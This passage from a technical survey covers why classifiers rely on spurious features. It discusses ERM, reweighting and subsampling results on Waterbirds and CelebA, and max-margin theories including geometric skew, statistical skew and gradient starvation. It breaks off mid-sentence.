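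LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the effect of model size also depends on the balance between classes. They fine-tuned pretrained networks of increasing size until the training loss was close to zero. When the classes were suitably balanced, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all the training data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising well beyond the size at which models reached 100% training accuracy. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, extra size either had no effect on worst-group accuracy or reduced it. When they repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments on Waterbirds with balanced classes, the benefit of size was much greater.

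LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 experiments as ERM on imbalanced classes, but Sagawa and colleagues reported the harmful effect of model size under the reweighted loss. This difference makes the results easier to reconcile. Sagawa and colleagues showed that extra capacity can cancel the benefit of reweighting groups in models trained from random weights or built on fixed features. The later studies trained all the weights of pretrained networks, without reweighting the groups. Their results make it unlikely that fitting every training example always hurts the worst group, since the larger networks of LaBonte and colleagues fitted every example and still improved on that group.

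### Why ERM scores differ so much

Papers that report an ERM baseline on Waterbirds often give a worst-group accuracy between 60% and 75%, but the full range is wider:

| Source | How they chose the training settings | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Fixed, trained to convergence | 39.5% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Fixed, 300 epochs | 60.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Best worst-group validation accuracy | 63.7% |
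| Liu and colleagues | Best worst-group validation accuracy | 72.6% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Stopping point by plain validation accuracy | 74.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Best worst-group validation accuracy, 50 combinations | 85.5% |

Stopping time alone can have a large effect, as the rise from 6.7% after one epoch to 60.0% after 300 showed. Learning rate and weight decay (which works much like an L2 penalty) matter too. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, ran each five times, and found that results depended most on the learning rate. Their best ERM network used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times lower than in the 300-epoch run of Sagawa and colleagues, with a weight decay of 0.001 and batches of only four images. It did best after about 257 epochs. Even among their five best combinations, worst-group accuracy ranged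 from 79.4% to 85.6%. They changed several settings at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

Experiments can also use different networks. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) used a pretrained ResNet-18 and the Adam optimiser on Waterbirds. Its learning rate for ERM was ten times the rate for the reweighting methods it compared with ERM.

Some of the spread remains unexplained. According to *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023), Liu and colleagues tuned their own method over three pairs of learning rate and weight decay. Sagawa and colleagues searched the same three pairs. If Liu and colleagues also used them for ERM, the choice of settings can hardly explain the nine-point difference between the two baselines. Implementation details or chance differences between training runs may be responsible.

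Average accuracy does not reveal such differences. The ERM networks with worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 72.6% both had an average accuracy of 97.3%. Sagawa and colleagues' network got 60% on waterbirds on land and 79% on landbirds on water, while Liu and colleagues' network got 72.6% and 73.3%. Liu and colleagues' network did better on the rarest group, waterbirds on land, and slightly worse on some larger groups, and these differences cancelled out in the weighted average.

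Idrissi and colleagues also measured how much ERM gains from group labels in the validation set. When they selected ERM models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group test accuracy fell by 15.6 percentage points, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not). When they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, it fell by 9.4 points.

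Their worst-group accuracy of 85.5% shows that minimising the average loss can produce a network that classifies most waterbirds on land correctly. But they found that network by comparing many candidates on a validation set with group labels and balanced backgrounds, which someone unaware of the spurious correlation would not have. Tuning also helps much more on some datasets than on others. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 79.7%, almost double the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, but on MultiNLI they reached only 67.6%, compared with 65.7% for Sagawa and colleagues.

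## Theory: when memorising the exceptions costs less than learning the core feature

Sagawa and colleagues supported the explanation from their simulations by analysing a linear model, where one can calculate exactly how much memorising an example increases the norm of the weights.

### A linear model with room to memorise

Each input consists of a core feature, a spurious feature and a large number N of noise features. The core and spurious features are now single numbers instead of 100 each, with variances σ²_core and σ²_spu. As in the simulations, the core feature centres on the label y, and the spurious feature centres on y in the majority groups and on −y in the minority groups. The noise features are random numbers that carry no information about the label or the attribute. Their scale shrinks as N grows, so that the noise part of every example has roughly the same squared length, s.

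The classifier gives one weight to the core feature, one to the spurious feature and one to each noise feature. The noise weights make memorising possible because random vectors in high dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose training adds α times one example's noise vector, whose squared length is s, to the noise weights. That example's score changes by α·s, while the scores of all other examples, including new ones, barely change. The squared length of the weights, ‖w‖², grows by α²·s. Raising one example's score by b therefore requires α = b/s and adds b²/s to ‖w‖².

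With enough noise features, some linear classifier fits every training example. Sagawa and colleagues define the trained model as the limit of training with an ever weaker L2 penalty. This limit is the max-margin classifier, which gradient descent also tends to. It has the smallest ‖w‖² of all classifiers with y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example, so it favours the features that can supply this margin while adding the least to ‖w‖².

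### Why reweighting leads to the same classifier

The requirement y·f(x) ≥ 1 is the same for every example, whatever its weight in the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as putting three copies of it in the training set. The copies sit at the same point, so the separating line with the widest margin does not move.

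For a confident correct answer, the logistic loss is close to e^(−margin), so multiplying it by a weight k is nearly the same as reducing the margin by ln k. On Waterbirds, reweighting gives a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, and ln 62 is about 4.1. That reduction matters a great deal when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. Reweighting can therefore help early in training, but its effect fades as the model's weights grow. Wang and his co-authors attribute this to the exponential tail of the loss. They proved that with a loss that falls more slowly, like 1/margin, linear models keep responding to the example weights even after they fit all the data.

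Group DRO changes the example weights during training, but it has the same problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that any reweighting method ends up at practically the same model as ERM if it fits all the data and its example weights settle at positive values. Their simplest case is linear regression with more parameters than examples. Whatever the example weights are, every gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one such combination fits all the labels. In a test on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The proof extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. An L2 penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to lower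 training performance noticeably, which agrees with the experiments in which reweighting needed a strong penalty to work.

### Theorem 1 and its conditions

The main theorem of Sagawa and colleagues has two halves. The half about overparameterised models applies when N is large enough and the data meet five conditions:

- There are at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example.
- There are at least 100 minority examples.
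- The core feature is noisy: σ²_core ≥ 1.
- The spurious feature is very clean: σ²_spu ≤ 1/(16 ln(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples.
- The noise vectors are not too long: s ≤ n_maj/360,000.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the max-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of new examples wrong in its worst group. The conditions require at least 200,000 majority examples, and at that minimum σ²_spu can be at most about 0.004, less than 1/250 of the core feature's variance.

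The other half removes the noise features (N = 0). With σ²_core = 1, a noise-free spurious feature, one minority example in 2,001 and unlimited data, reweighted training produces a model with a worst-group error below one quarter. The model's weights converge to 2 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious feature, which gives an error of about 16% in every group.

Two propositions about ‖w‖² explain the contrast. Proposition 1 shows that some classifier fits all the data without the core feature, with ‖w‖² at most γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/s, where n_min is the number of minority examples and the γs are constants. This classifier uses the spurious feature for the majority and memorises the minority. Proposition 2 shows that every classifier that fits the data without the spurious feature has ‖w‖² of at least γ₃·n/s, where n is the total number of examples. The core feature is noisy in all groups, so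 such a classifier has to memorise a fixed fraction of the whole training set. When n_min is a tiny part of n, using the spurious feature allows a smaller norm.

The propositions compare only classifiers that ignore one of the two features, whereas the max-margin classifier may use both. The full proof covers every mixture in two steps:

1. **The max-margin classifier memorises few majority examples.** Sagawa and colleagues construct a classifier with a weight of 1.31 on the spurious feature and enough noise weight to fit each minority example, at a cost of about 1.7 + 6.8·n_min/s. The max-margin classifier cannot cost more. Each example it memorises costs at least about 0.81/s, so it can memorise at most about 8.4 majority examples per minority example. With 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, that is less than 0.5% of the majority.
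2. **A classifier that memorises so few majority examples must use the spurious feature.** The core feature alone would leave many majority examples short of their margin. To leave only 0.5% short, the classifier needs a large weight on the spurious feature, and the same weight pushes new minority examples towards the wrong label. When σ²_core is at least 1, this puts the error on them at two thirds or more.

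### A worked example

Suppose a smaller dataset has 1,000 training examples, of which 50 are counterexamples. Let the core noise have variance 1, the spurious feature have no noise, and the noise vectors be exactly at right angles to each other, with squared length s. The weights on the two features also add about 1 to ‖w‖², which we can ignore if s is not large. We first compare two extreme solutions, one with zero weight on the core feature and the other with zero weight on the spurious feature.

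**Spurious feature only.** Give the spurious feature a weight u between 0 and 1. A majority example then has a margin of u and needs another 1 − u from its noise vector. A counterexample has a margin of −u and needs 1 + u. Raising a margin by b costs b²/s, so the total cost is

[950·(1 − u)² + 50·(1 + u)²] / s.

This is smallest at u = (950 − 50)/1,000 = 0.9, where it equals (9.5 + 180.5)/s = 190/s. The 50 counterexamples contribute 180.5 of the 190. With M majority examples and m counterexamples, the same steps give a minimum of 4mM/((m + M)s).

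**Core feature only.** If the core feature has weight c, it gives every example, from either kind of group, a margin of c·(1 + z), where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. When this margin is below 1, the noise vector has to make up the shortfall. The expected total cost is 1,000/s times the average squared shortfall. A numerical search finds the minimum at c ≈ 0.68, where the average squared shortfall is 0.462 and the cost is 462/s. At this weight, the core feature alone puts only 16% of the examples on the wrong side of the boundary, but 68% have a margin below 1 and need some help from the noise vector.

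The spurious solution costs less than half as much as the core solution, but the true max-margin classifier mixes the two and has a lower cost than either. Minimising the cost over both weights gives about 0.47 for the core feature and 0.84 for the spurious feature, at a cost of 137/s. A new counterexample then gets a score of 0.47·(1 + z) − 0.84 in the direction of its label. This score is negative 79% of the time, so the classifier gets most new counterexamples wrong even though it uses the core feature to some extent, as the Waterbirds networks do.

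### Why subsampling changes the solution

Discarding 900 of the 950 majority examples at random leaves 50 majority and 50 minority examples. The spurious feature now helps as many examples as it harms, so the best weight for a solution that uses only that feature is (50 − 50)/100 = 0. This solution has to memorise all 100 examples, at a cost of 100/s. The core solution's cost falls by a factor of ten to 46/s, which is now the lower of the two. Adding the spurious feature to the core solution no longer reduces the cost, so the max-margin classifier uses only the core feature and has an error of 16% in every group.

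Reweighting also balances the groups, but it keeps all 950 majority examples, and the model must still fit each of them with a margin. Doing that through the noisy core feature requires a large weight norm. Subsampling removes most of these examples and, with them, most of the norm needed to fit them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore predicted that subsampling would help large models where reweighting failed, and their results on Waterbirds and CelebA matched this prediction.

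The same example also shows the effect of memorisation. The table gives the error on new counterexamples. The column without noise features assumes unlimited data in the same proportions.

| Training | No noise features | Many noise features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, all data | 68% | 79% |
| Reweighted loss, all data | 16% | 79% |
| Plain loss, subsampled data | 16% | 16% |

Plain ERM does badly in both columns. Without noise features, it converges to the most accurate predictor for the training distribution. As with Colored MNIST, that predictor also uses the spurious feature, with a weight of ln 19 ≈ 2.9 against 2 for the core feature. In this model, the ability to memorise makes plain ERM only somewhat worse, and mainly cancels the benefit of reweighting. The "below one quarter" half of Theorem 1 likewise holds only for the reweighted loss. In the theorem's setting, plain ERM without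 noise features would misclassify more than 99% of new minority examples.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, found another reason why subsampling moves the max-margin classifier, which does not depend on counting memorised examples. The max-margin boundary depends only on the outermost points of each class or group, and a larger sample tends to have more extreme points. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 3.2, and the largest of 50 is about 2.2. If one class has 1,000 examples and the other has 50, the midpoint between their outermost points lies about half a unit too close to the small class. Subsampling the larger class to 50 examples moves the midpoint back to the middle. If the features come from a uniform distribution, which has a sharp edge, both samples have points close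 to the edge and subsampling makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved similar results for groups and for data with many noise dimensions.

This effect is real but probably too small to explain Waterbirds. In their one-dimensional analysis, the two classes are far enough apart for the training data to be separable, so errors are rare. With p majority and m minority examples, the worst-class error of ERM is between 1/p and 1/m. For m = 56, the size of the smallest class in Waterbirds, that is less than 2%, whereas ERM misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land.

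Discarding data is also worthwhile only when the model can fit every example. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies last-layer retraining when the final layer has fewer parameters than there are examples and cannot perfectly separate the classes. It derives exact formulas for imbalanced classes, not groups, assuming normally distributed data and squared loss. Reweighting works in this case, but the best weight is larger than the ratio of the class sizes. If 20% of examples belong to the rare class and there are five examples per parameter, each rare example should count 7 times as much as a common one, rather than 4. When the classes are moderately well separated, the formulas give an error of 5.5% with this weight and 9.1% with subsampling. But if there are more than twice as many parameters as rare examples, no finite weight equalises the errors of the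 two classes.

### Spurious correlations in high-dimensional regression

In the model of Sagawa and colleagues, the spurious feature carries information that the core feature lacks. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed plain ERM when the spurious feature carries no such information. Each input consists of a core part x and a spurious part v, both with many dimensions. The target g is a linear function of x plus random noise. The spurious part is correlated with x, and so with g, but it gives no further information about g once x is known, so the best predictor ignores it.

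One way to measure how much a model relies on the blue water in a photograph of a boat is to replace the boat with a randomly chosen object and check whether the output still leans towards "boat". Formally, C measures reliance on the spurious part v. It is the covariance between the original target g and the model's output on (x′, v), where x′ is a new core part drawn independently of everything else. If the model ignores v, C is zero. A larger C guarantees a higher loss on data in which the core and spurious parts are independent.

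Ordinary linear regression with more examples than weights has a C of zero on average, however strongly v and x are correlated. Its estimate equals the true weights plus an error that comes only from the noise in the targets. Reliance appears when training adds an L2 penalty λ‖w‖². Bombari and Mondelli derived a formula for C in terms of the covariance of the data and an effective penalty τ, which grows with λ and is nearly equal to it when data are plentiful. With one core and one spurious feature, both of variance 1 and with correlation r, it reduces to

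C = r²τ / ((1 + τ)² − r²).

For r = 0.9 this gives:

| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The penalty is on squared weights, so it is smaller when the weight is split between two correlated features than when it is all on one. C peaks at τ = 0.44 and then falls, but only because a strong penalty shrinks all the outputs. The spurious weight keeps growing relative to the core weight, from zero to almost 90% of it. In classification only the sign of the score matters, so this ratio is a better guide there than C, and it shows that a strong penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. This may partly explain why the strongly penalised ERM network on Waterbirds did so badly on waterbirds on land, though that network was neither linear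 nor trained on a squared loss.

The upper bound on C depends on the covariance of the data. It rises when most of the variation in v lies along a few directions, which is how Bombari and Mondelli formalise the idea that a spurious feature is "simple". It falls when v varies a lot among inputs with the same x, since v is then a poor substitute for x. To test the role of simplicity, they took 10,000 images of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The more evenly they spread the variation in the backgrounds across directions, the less the regression relied on the background.

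They also proved that reliance on the spurious feature accompanies good average performance. As λ rises from zero, the test loss on data like the training data first falls and later rises. If there are enough examples per dimension and the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance, C is still rising at the λ where that loss is lowest. Tuning the penalty on ordinary validation data therefore selects a model that relies on the spurious feature to some degree. The penalty reduces the damage from noisy targets but also shrinks the core weights, and the correlated spurious feature partly compensates for that shrinkage. This reliance raises the loss on data where the correlation is absent.

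An overparameterised model can rely on the spurious feature without an explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli proved that regression on a very large number of random nonlinear features makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a positive penalty, even when its own penalty λ is zero. The size of this implicit penalty depends on how nonlinear the features are. With tanh, a standard choice, it was about 0.05 and the model relied on the spurious feature, whereas with almost linear features it was about 0.005 and the reliance nearly vanished. A small neural network trained with little or no penalty on coloured digits, and on the boats and trucks, also relied on the spurious feature. This is one reason for large models to use spurious features that add no information. But the measure C is an average over all inputs, so the theory does not predict how often a model will misclassify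 examples from a minority group.

### Which assumptions carry the results

Theorem 1 depends most on the noise in the core feature. The last step of its proof needs that noise to be large. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the same argument guarantees only that the worst-group error is at least about 7%, and as the noise goes to zero it guarantees nothing. In the worked example, halving the standard deviation of the core noise lowers the cost of the core solution from 462/s to about 74/s, well below the 190/s of the spurious solution. The best mixture then misclassifies about 11% of new counterexamples, down from 79%.

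The spurious solution can have a smaller norm than the core solution at a much lower majority share than the theorem requires. The theorem requires about 2,000 majority examples per counterexample and Waterbirds has 19, but the 2,000 comes from loose bounds in the proof. In the worked example, the spurious solution has the smaller norm whenever counterexamples make up less than about 13% of the data, and in Waterbirds they make up 5%.

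The linearity assumption is harder to assess. The theorem takes the features as given, while a deep network learns its features and can make the core feature cleaner or noisier as it trains, so the theorem is at most an analogy for a network trained end to end. The closest real case is the logistic regression that Sagawa and colleagues trained on image features from a fixed network, where reweighting stopped helping once the model could fit all the data. Those features may well indicate the bird only noisily, even though the bird itself determines the label.

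Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the spurious feature may not be less noisy than the core feature. They suggest that a classifier based on the core features might be accurate but need larger weights, which would lead training to avoid it.

By the memorisation argument, a max-margin classifier should favour the core feature when that feature is perfect. With a weight of 1, a noise-free core feature gives all 1,000 examples their full margin, so nothing needs memorising. With s = 1 and both features on the same scale, the classifier would give the core feature about 200 times the weight of the spurious one. The core feature would have to be about 14 times smaller in scale before using it alone required a larger weight norm than using the spurious feature and memorising the 50 counterexamples. Bayat and colleagues relied on such a difference in scale in their simulation.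 Yet max-margin classifiers can use shortcuts even when the core feature predicts every label, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes, and noise in the core feature cannot explain those cases.

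## Theory: why reliance persists when the core feature predicts the label perfectly

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for an explanation that does not assume a noisy core feature. They started from the four-point dataset of cows and camels, where the max-margin classifier ignores the background, and asked what real data have that this dataset lacks.

The task was deliberately easy. The core feature determines the label and has the same distribution in training and in later use. The spurious feature takes only two values, is independent of the core feature once the label is known, and occupies a separate part of the input. Each condition rules out a known cause of classifier failure, but max-margin classifiers still failed. In one test, the core feature consisted of 50,000 random nonlinear functions of a handwritten digit, the label was whether the digit was below 5, and the spurious feature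 was one extra number. Stronger correlations in training led to lower accuracy when the correlation was reversed.

### Geometric skew

The four-point drawing puts all cows on grass on the same dot, but real cows vary. Among 475 cows on grass, a few will look rather like camels and lie close to the vertical line that separates the animals. The 25 cows on sand probably include none like this, so they lie farther from the line. Tilting the line towards the background rule moves it away from the camel-like cows on grass and closer to the cows on sand. This widens the margin, so the max-margin line is a tilted one.

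The same argument works in terms of weights. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs larger weights to give a margin of 1 to more examples. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth on handwritten digits and small photographs. They do not explain it, but suspect it happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. Let ‖w_all‖ be the length of the shortest core-only weights that fit the whole training set, and ‖w_min‖ the length of the shortest that fit just the counterexamples. The gap between them is the geometric skew. When it is large, a classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority and adding only enough core weight to fit the counterexamples.

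With κ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and a spurious feature of +1 or −1, their theorem bounds the spurious weight of the max-margin classifier:

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1.

If κ is 0.04, the spurious weight lies between 0.6 and 24. If κ is 1, meaning the counterexamples alone are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, the upper bound is zero, so the classifier does not use the spurious feature. The lower bound also requires that the core-only weights are not too small.

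To illustrate the bounds, suppose the core feature is a single number, positive for cows and negative for camels, with an absolute value of at least 1 for every counterexample. The table shows how the max-margin classifier changes as the smallest absolute value among the majority examples gets closer to zero.

| Core value of most awkward majority example | κ | Bounds on spurious weight | Spurious weight | Core weight | Misclassifies new counterexamples with a core value below |
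|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.6 to 24 | 0.92 | 1.92 | 0.48 |

In the middle row, the classifier uses the background but would still recognise every training cow if it stood on sand instead of grass, because no core value is below 0.5. In the last row, it would misclassify only the awkward cows. Geometric skew therefore guarantees some reliance on the spurious feature, but the number of errors depends on how many examples lie close to the boundary.

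That number can be large in real data. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear max-margin classifier to predict obesity from 20 features, such as height, weight and habits. On the original data, it classified every test person correctly. They then selected a training set in which use of public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. The new classifier was correct for 99.5% of the test people who fit the correlation and 57.2% of those who did not. With 591 training examples and 20 features, the classifier was far from overparameterised, so geometric skew does not require excess capacity.

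The theorem covers linear classifiers, but ResNets failed in similar ways. One was trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Each photograph had a coloured line whose colour matched the class half of the time, and accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when the match no longer held. In another experiment, on cats and dogs, 99.9% of the training pictures had a blue tint and 0.1% a green one. Accuracy was at least 20 points lower on all-green test pictures, even though tint did not correlate with the label in training.

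Nagarajan and colleagues trace this failure to the difference between the green and blue colour channels. For a bluish picture, this difference is a copy of the picture, and for a greenish one it is a negative. A pattern that separates dogs from cats in the copies therefore favours the wrong label for greenish pictures. The failure was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were greenish. A check for visible features that accompany the label would have missed this correlation.

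### Statistical skew

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier very slowly, and on the way it can rely on a spurious feature that the max-margin classifier ignores. This happens even on the four-point dataset. All scores start at zero, so every example has the same influence on the first step. The core feature agrees with the label in every example, so the first step moves the core weight by 1 times the step size. With a 95% correlation, the spurious feature agrees in 95% of examples and disagrees in 5%, so the same step moves the spurious weight by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times the step size. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect of the group sizes statistical skew.

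Later steps take a long time to undo the first ones. For the exponential loss e^(−y·f(x)), which is close to the logistic loss for confident correct answers, Nagarajan and colleagues solved the whole course of training. If p is the share of majority examples and t the training time in very small steps, then

w_core + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_core − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

For p = 0.95 this gives:

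| Training time t | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | near 0 | near 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The spurious weight rises throughout training towards ½ ln 19 ≈ 1.47, the value at which the few counterexamples, with their larger losses, balance the many majority examples. Its influence fades only because the core weight keeps growing. That growth is logarithmic, so the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight shrinks like 1/ln t. A stronger correlation raises the limit, to 2.3 when 99% of examples are in the majority.

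The core weight is larger than the spurious weight throughout, so this classifier gets all four points right. Statistical skew alone causes no errors here, but it could if the spurious feature becomes stronger in later use, or if the core feature is weaker in some new examples than in the training data.

To test the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to remove geometric skew. They took 30,000 images of digits and made two copies of each, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. The control dataset contained each copy once. For the skewed dataset, they duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin classifier is the same for both datasets. The network trained on the skewed dataset nevertheless relied more on the spurious feature. A similar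 experiment with coloured lines on photographs had the same outcome, although even the network trained on balanced data was not fully robust in that case. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that neural networks also fail for reasons their linear theory does not cover.

Reweighting removes the statistical skew, because the groups then contribute equally to the first gradient step, but it does not remove the geometric skew. Subsampling can reduce both, since it also discards most of the majority examples that are hard to fit.

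### When memorising costs less than a perfect core feature

Geometric skew needs a core feature that varies within each class. Puli and colleagues removed even that variation. In their data model, each input is

x = (B·z, y, δ).

The first entry is a spurious attribute z, which matches the label 90% of the time, multiplied by a scale B. The second is the label itself, +1 or −1, so a classifier could predict perfectly from that entry alone. The remaining entries, δ, are random noise with variance 1. In a run with 300 inputs and 1,000 examples, B was 10. After 50,000 epochs the training loss was around 10⁻⁹, but the model classified only about 30% of new counterexamples correctly, compared with about 90% of new majority examples. A two-layer network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples with 100 inputs, also fitted all the training data but scored below 40% when the correlation was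 reversed.

Puli and colleagues attribute this to the preference for large margins. Their Theorem 1 concerns the max-margin classifier for n training examples, of which k are counterexamples, with d inputs. It applies when n is large enough and three further conditions hold:

- Fewer than one example in ten is a counterexample.
- There are enough noise inputs: d ≥ C₁·k·ln(3n).
- The spurious feature is large enough: B > C₂·√(d/k).

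C₁ and C₂ are constants. With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the spurious feature then contributes more to the score than the core feature (B·w_z > w_y, where w_z is the weight on the spurious feature and w_y the weight on the core feature). On a new counterexample, the two features push the score in opposite directions and the noise is as likely to help as to hurt, so the classifier is right less than half the time.

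The proof compares the squared lengths of the weight vectors of two kinds of classifier. The first ignores the core feature and uses the spurious feature for the majority and the noise to memorise the k counterexamples. A noise vector has a squared length of about d, so raising one example's score by 2 adds about 4/d to the squared length of the weights. The total is about 4k/d + 1/B², and the spurious feature's share, 1/B², is small because its scale B is large. The second kind relies on the core feature at least as much as on the spurious feature, and its weights have a squared length of at least about 10k/d when d is much larger than k. The max-margin classifier has the shortest weight vector that satisfies the margin constraints, so it must rely more on the spurious feature.

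In the earlier worked example, the max-margin classifier relied on the perfect core feature because the noise vectors had a squared length of only 1. Memorising the 50 counterexamples would have added about 190 to the squared norm of the weights, while using the core feature alone gave a squared norm of 1. If the noise vectors had a squared length of 2,000, memorising the counterexamples would add only about 0.1. Whether a max-margin classifier uses a perfect core feature therefore depends on how large that feature is compared with the noise that distinguishes one example from another.

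### What the theorem covers

A corollary extends the theorem to models with fewer weights than training examples. This matters because people rarely question logistic regression in that situation when one feature separates the classes perfectly. But the proof uses very loose bounds. Its constant C₁ is about 5.6 million, so the corollary strictly applies only to datasets with more than 100 million examples for each counterexample, far more than in the experiments of Puli and colleagues.

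The effect itself does not need such numbers. An approximate calculation of the max-margin classifier for random data, with 1,000 examples, 100 counterexamples and B = 10, gives the following:

| Inputs | Contribution of core feature | Contribution of spurious feature | Accuracy with 90% counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | about 100% |
| 800 | 0.57 | 0.62 | about 50% |

With 800 inputs, the max-margin classifier relies slightly more on the spurious feature. Puli and colleagues trained a model of this size with a very weak L2 penalty (10⁻⁸), which should bring it close to the max-margin classifier, and its accuracy was also about 50%. But with 300 inputs, the max-margin classifier would be almost perfect, so slow convergence is a more likely cause of their main run's failure than the preference for large margins. Gradient descent first found a solution that uses the spurious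 feature and memorised noise, and 50,000 epochs were too few to leave it.

Stronger penalties did not help, and with 800 inputs they made accuracy worse than training without a penalty. Puli and colleagues explain that when the weights must stay small, a model benefits more from using a spurious feature with a scale of 10 than a core feature with a scale of 1.

They also object to treating any positive weight on the spurious feature as a failure, though the theorem on geometric skew might suggest doing so. In another run of the same model, with 200 inputs, the classifier gave the spurious feature some weight and still scored 100% under the reversed correlation. The same kind of calculation suggests why. A linear model needs roughly 260 noise inputs to separate 100 arbitrary examples from 900 others, so it can fit the counterexamples without the core feature when it has 300 inputs but not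 when it has 200.

Puli and colleagues then proposed that a preference for uniform margins, meaning the same value of y·f(x) on every training example, would favour the core feature. Their Theorem 2 shows that a linear model with fewer weights than examples uses only the core feature (with probability 1) if its margins are all equal. The core feature has the same size in every example, while the spurious feature raises some margins and lowers others, and random noise cannot cancel these differences exactly. In an overparameterised model the noise can cancel them, so many classifiers have uniform margins, including some that use the spurious feature. The theorem therefore does not cover large networks, although margin-control losses, which penalise overly large margins, were also designed with such networks in mind.

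### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Other researchers start from the order in which networks learn features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call one feature simpler than another when the best classification boundary using only that feature has fewer straight pieces. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature.

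They built a dataset with one simple feature and 49 complex ones, which had five bands each. Any one of the 50 features was enough to determine the label. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values with values drawn from other examples. The network's scores separated the classes no better than chance when they did this to the simple feature, but as well as before when they did it to all 49 complex features. Networks trained on images that combined a handwritten digit (zero or one) with a photograph (a car or a truck) likewise used only the digit. They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a more general definition of features and established the bias for such networks.

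These datasets contain no counterexamples, so a network that ignores the complex features makes no errors in training. In an experiment closer to Waterbirds, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it pointed to the wrong class in about 5% of examples, while the complex features still predicted the class perfectly. The networks still relied only on the simple feature, which limited their accuracy to about 95%, although any of the complex features would have allowed 100%. In this experiment, simplicity bias also lowered accuracy on data like the training data.

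Gradient starvation may explain why a model stops learning after it has picked up the simple feature. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the next training step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the background gives most cows on grass a margin of 5, these cows have about 1/75 of their initial influence, so they contribute little to learning the shape of a cow.

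*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with points on a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and the network learns to use both coordinates. A small shift of the points makes the horizontal coordinate enough to separate the classes, and the network then ignores the vertical one. It still did so with longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

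When the horizontal coordinate left some errors, the network did learn the vertical one. In Waterbirds, the background leaves 240 errors, and these counterexamples keep their full influence until the network fits them. Starvation can therefore explain why the 4,555 majority images stop contributing to the core feature, but not why the counterexamples do not make up for them. The obvious candidate is memorisation, as in the simulation of Bayat and colleagues.

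### The first epochs of training

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed the start of training in a wide two-layer network with a squared loss. Each input is the sum of a core vector, a spurious vector and noise. Early in training such a network behaves almost like a linear model, which makes its output predictable. The contribution of each feature grows in proportion to the training time, to the squared length of its vector, and to a count:

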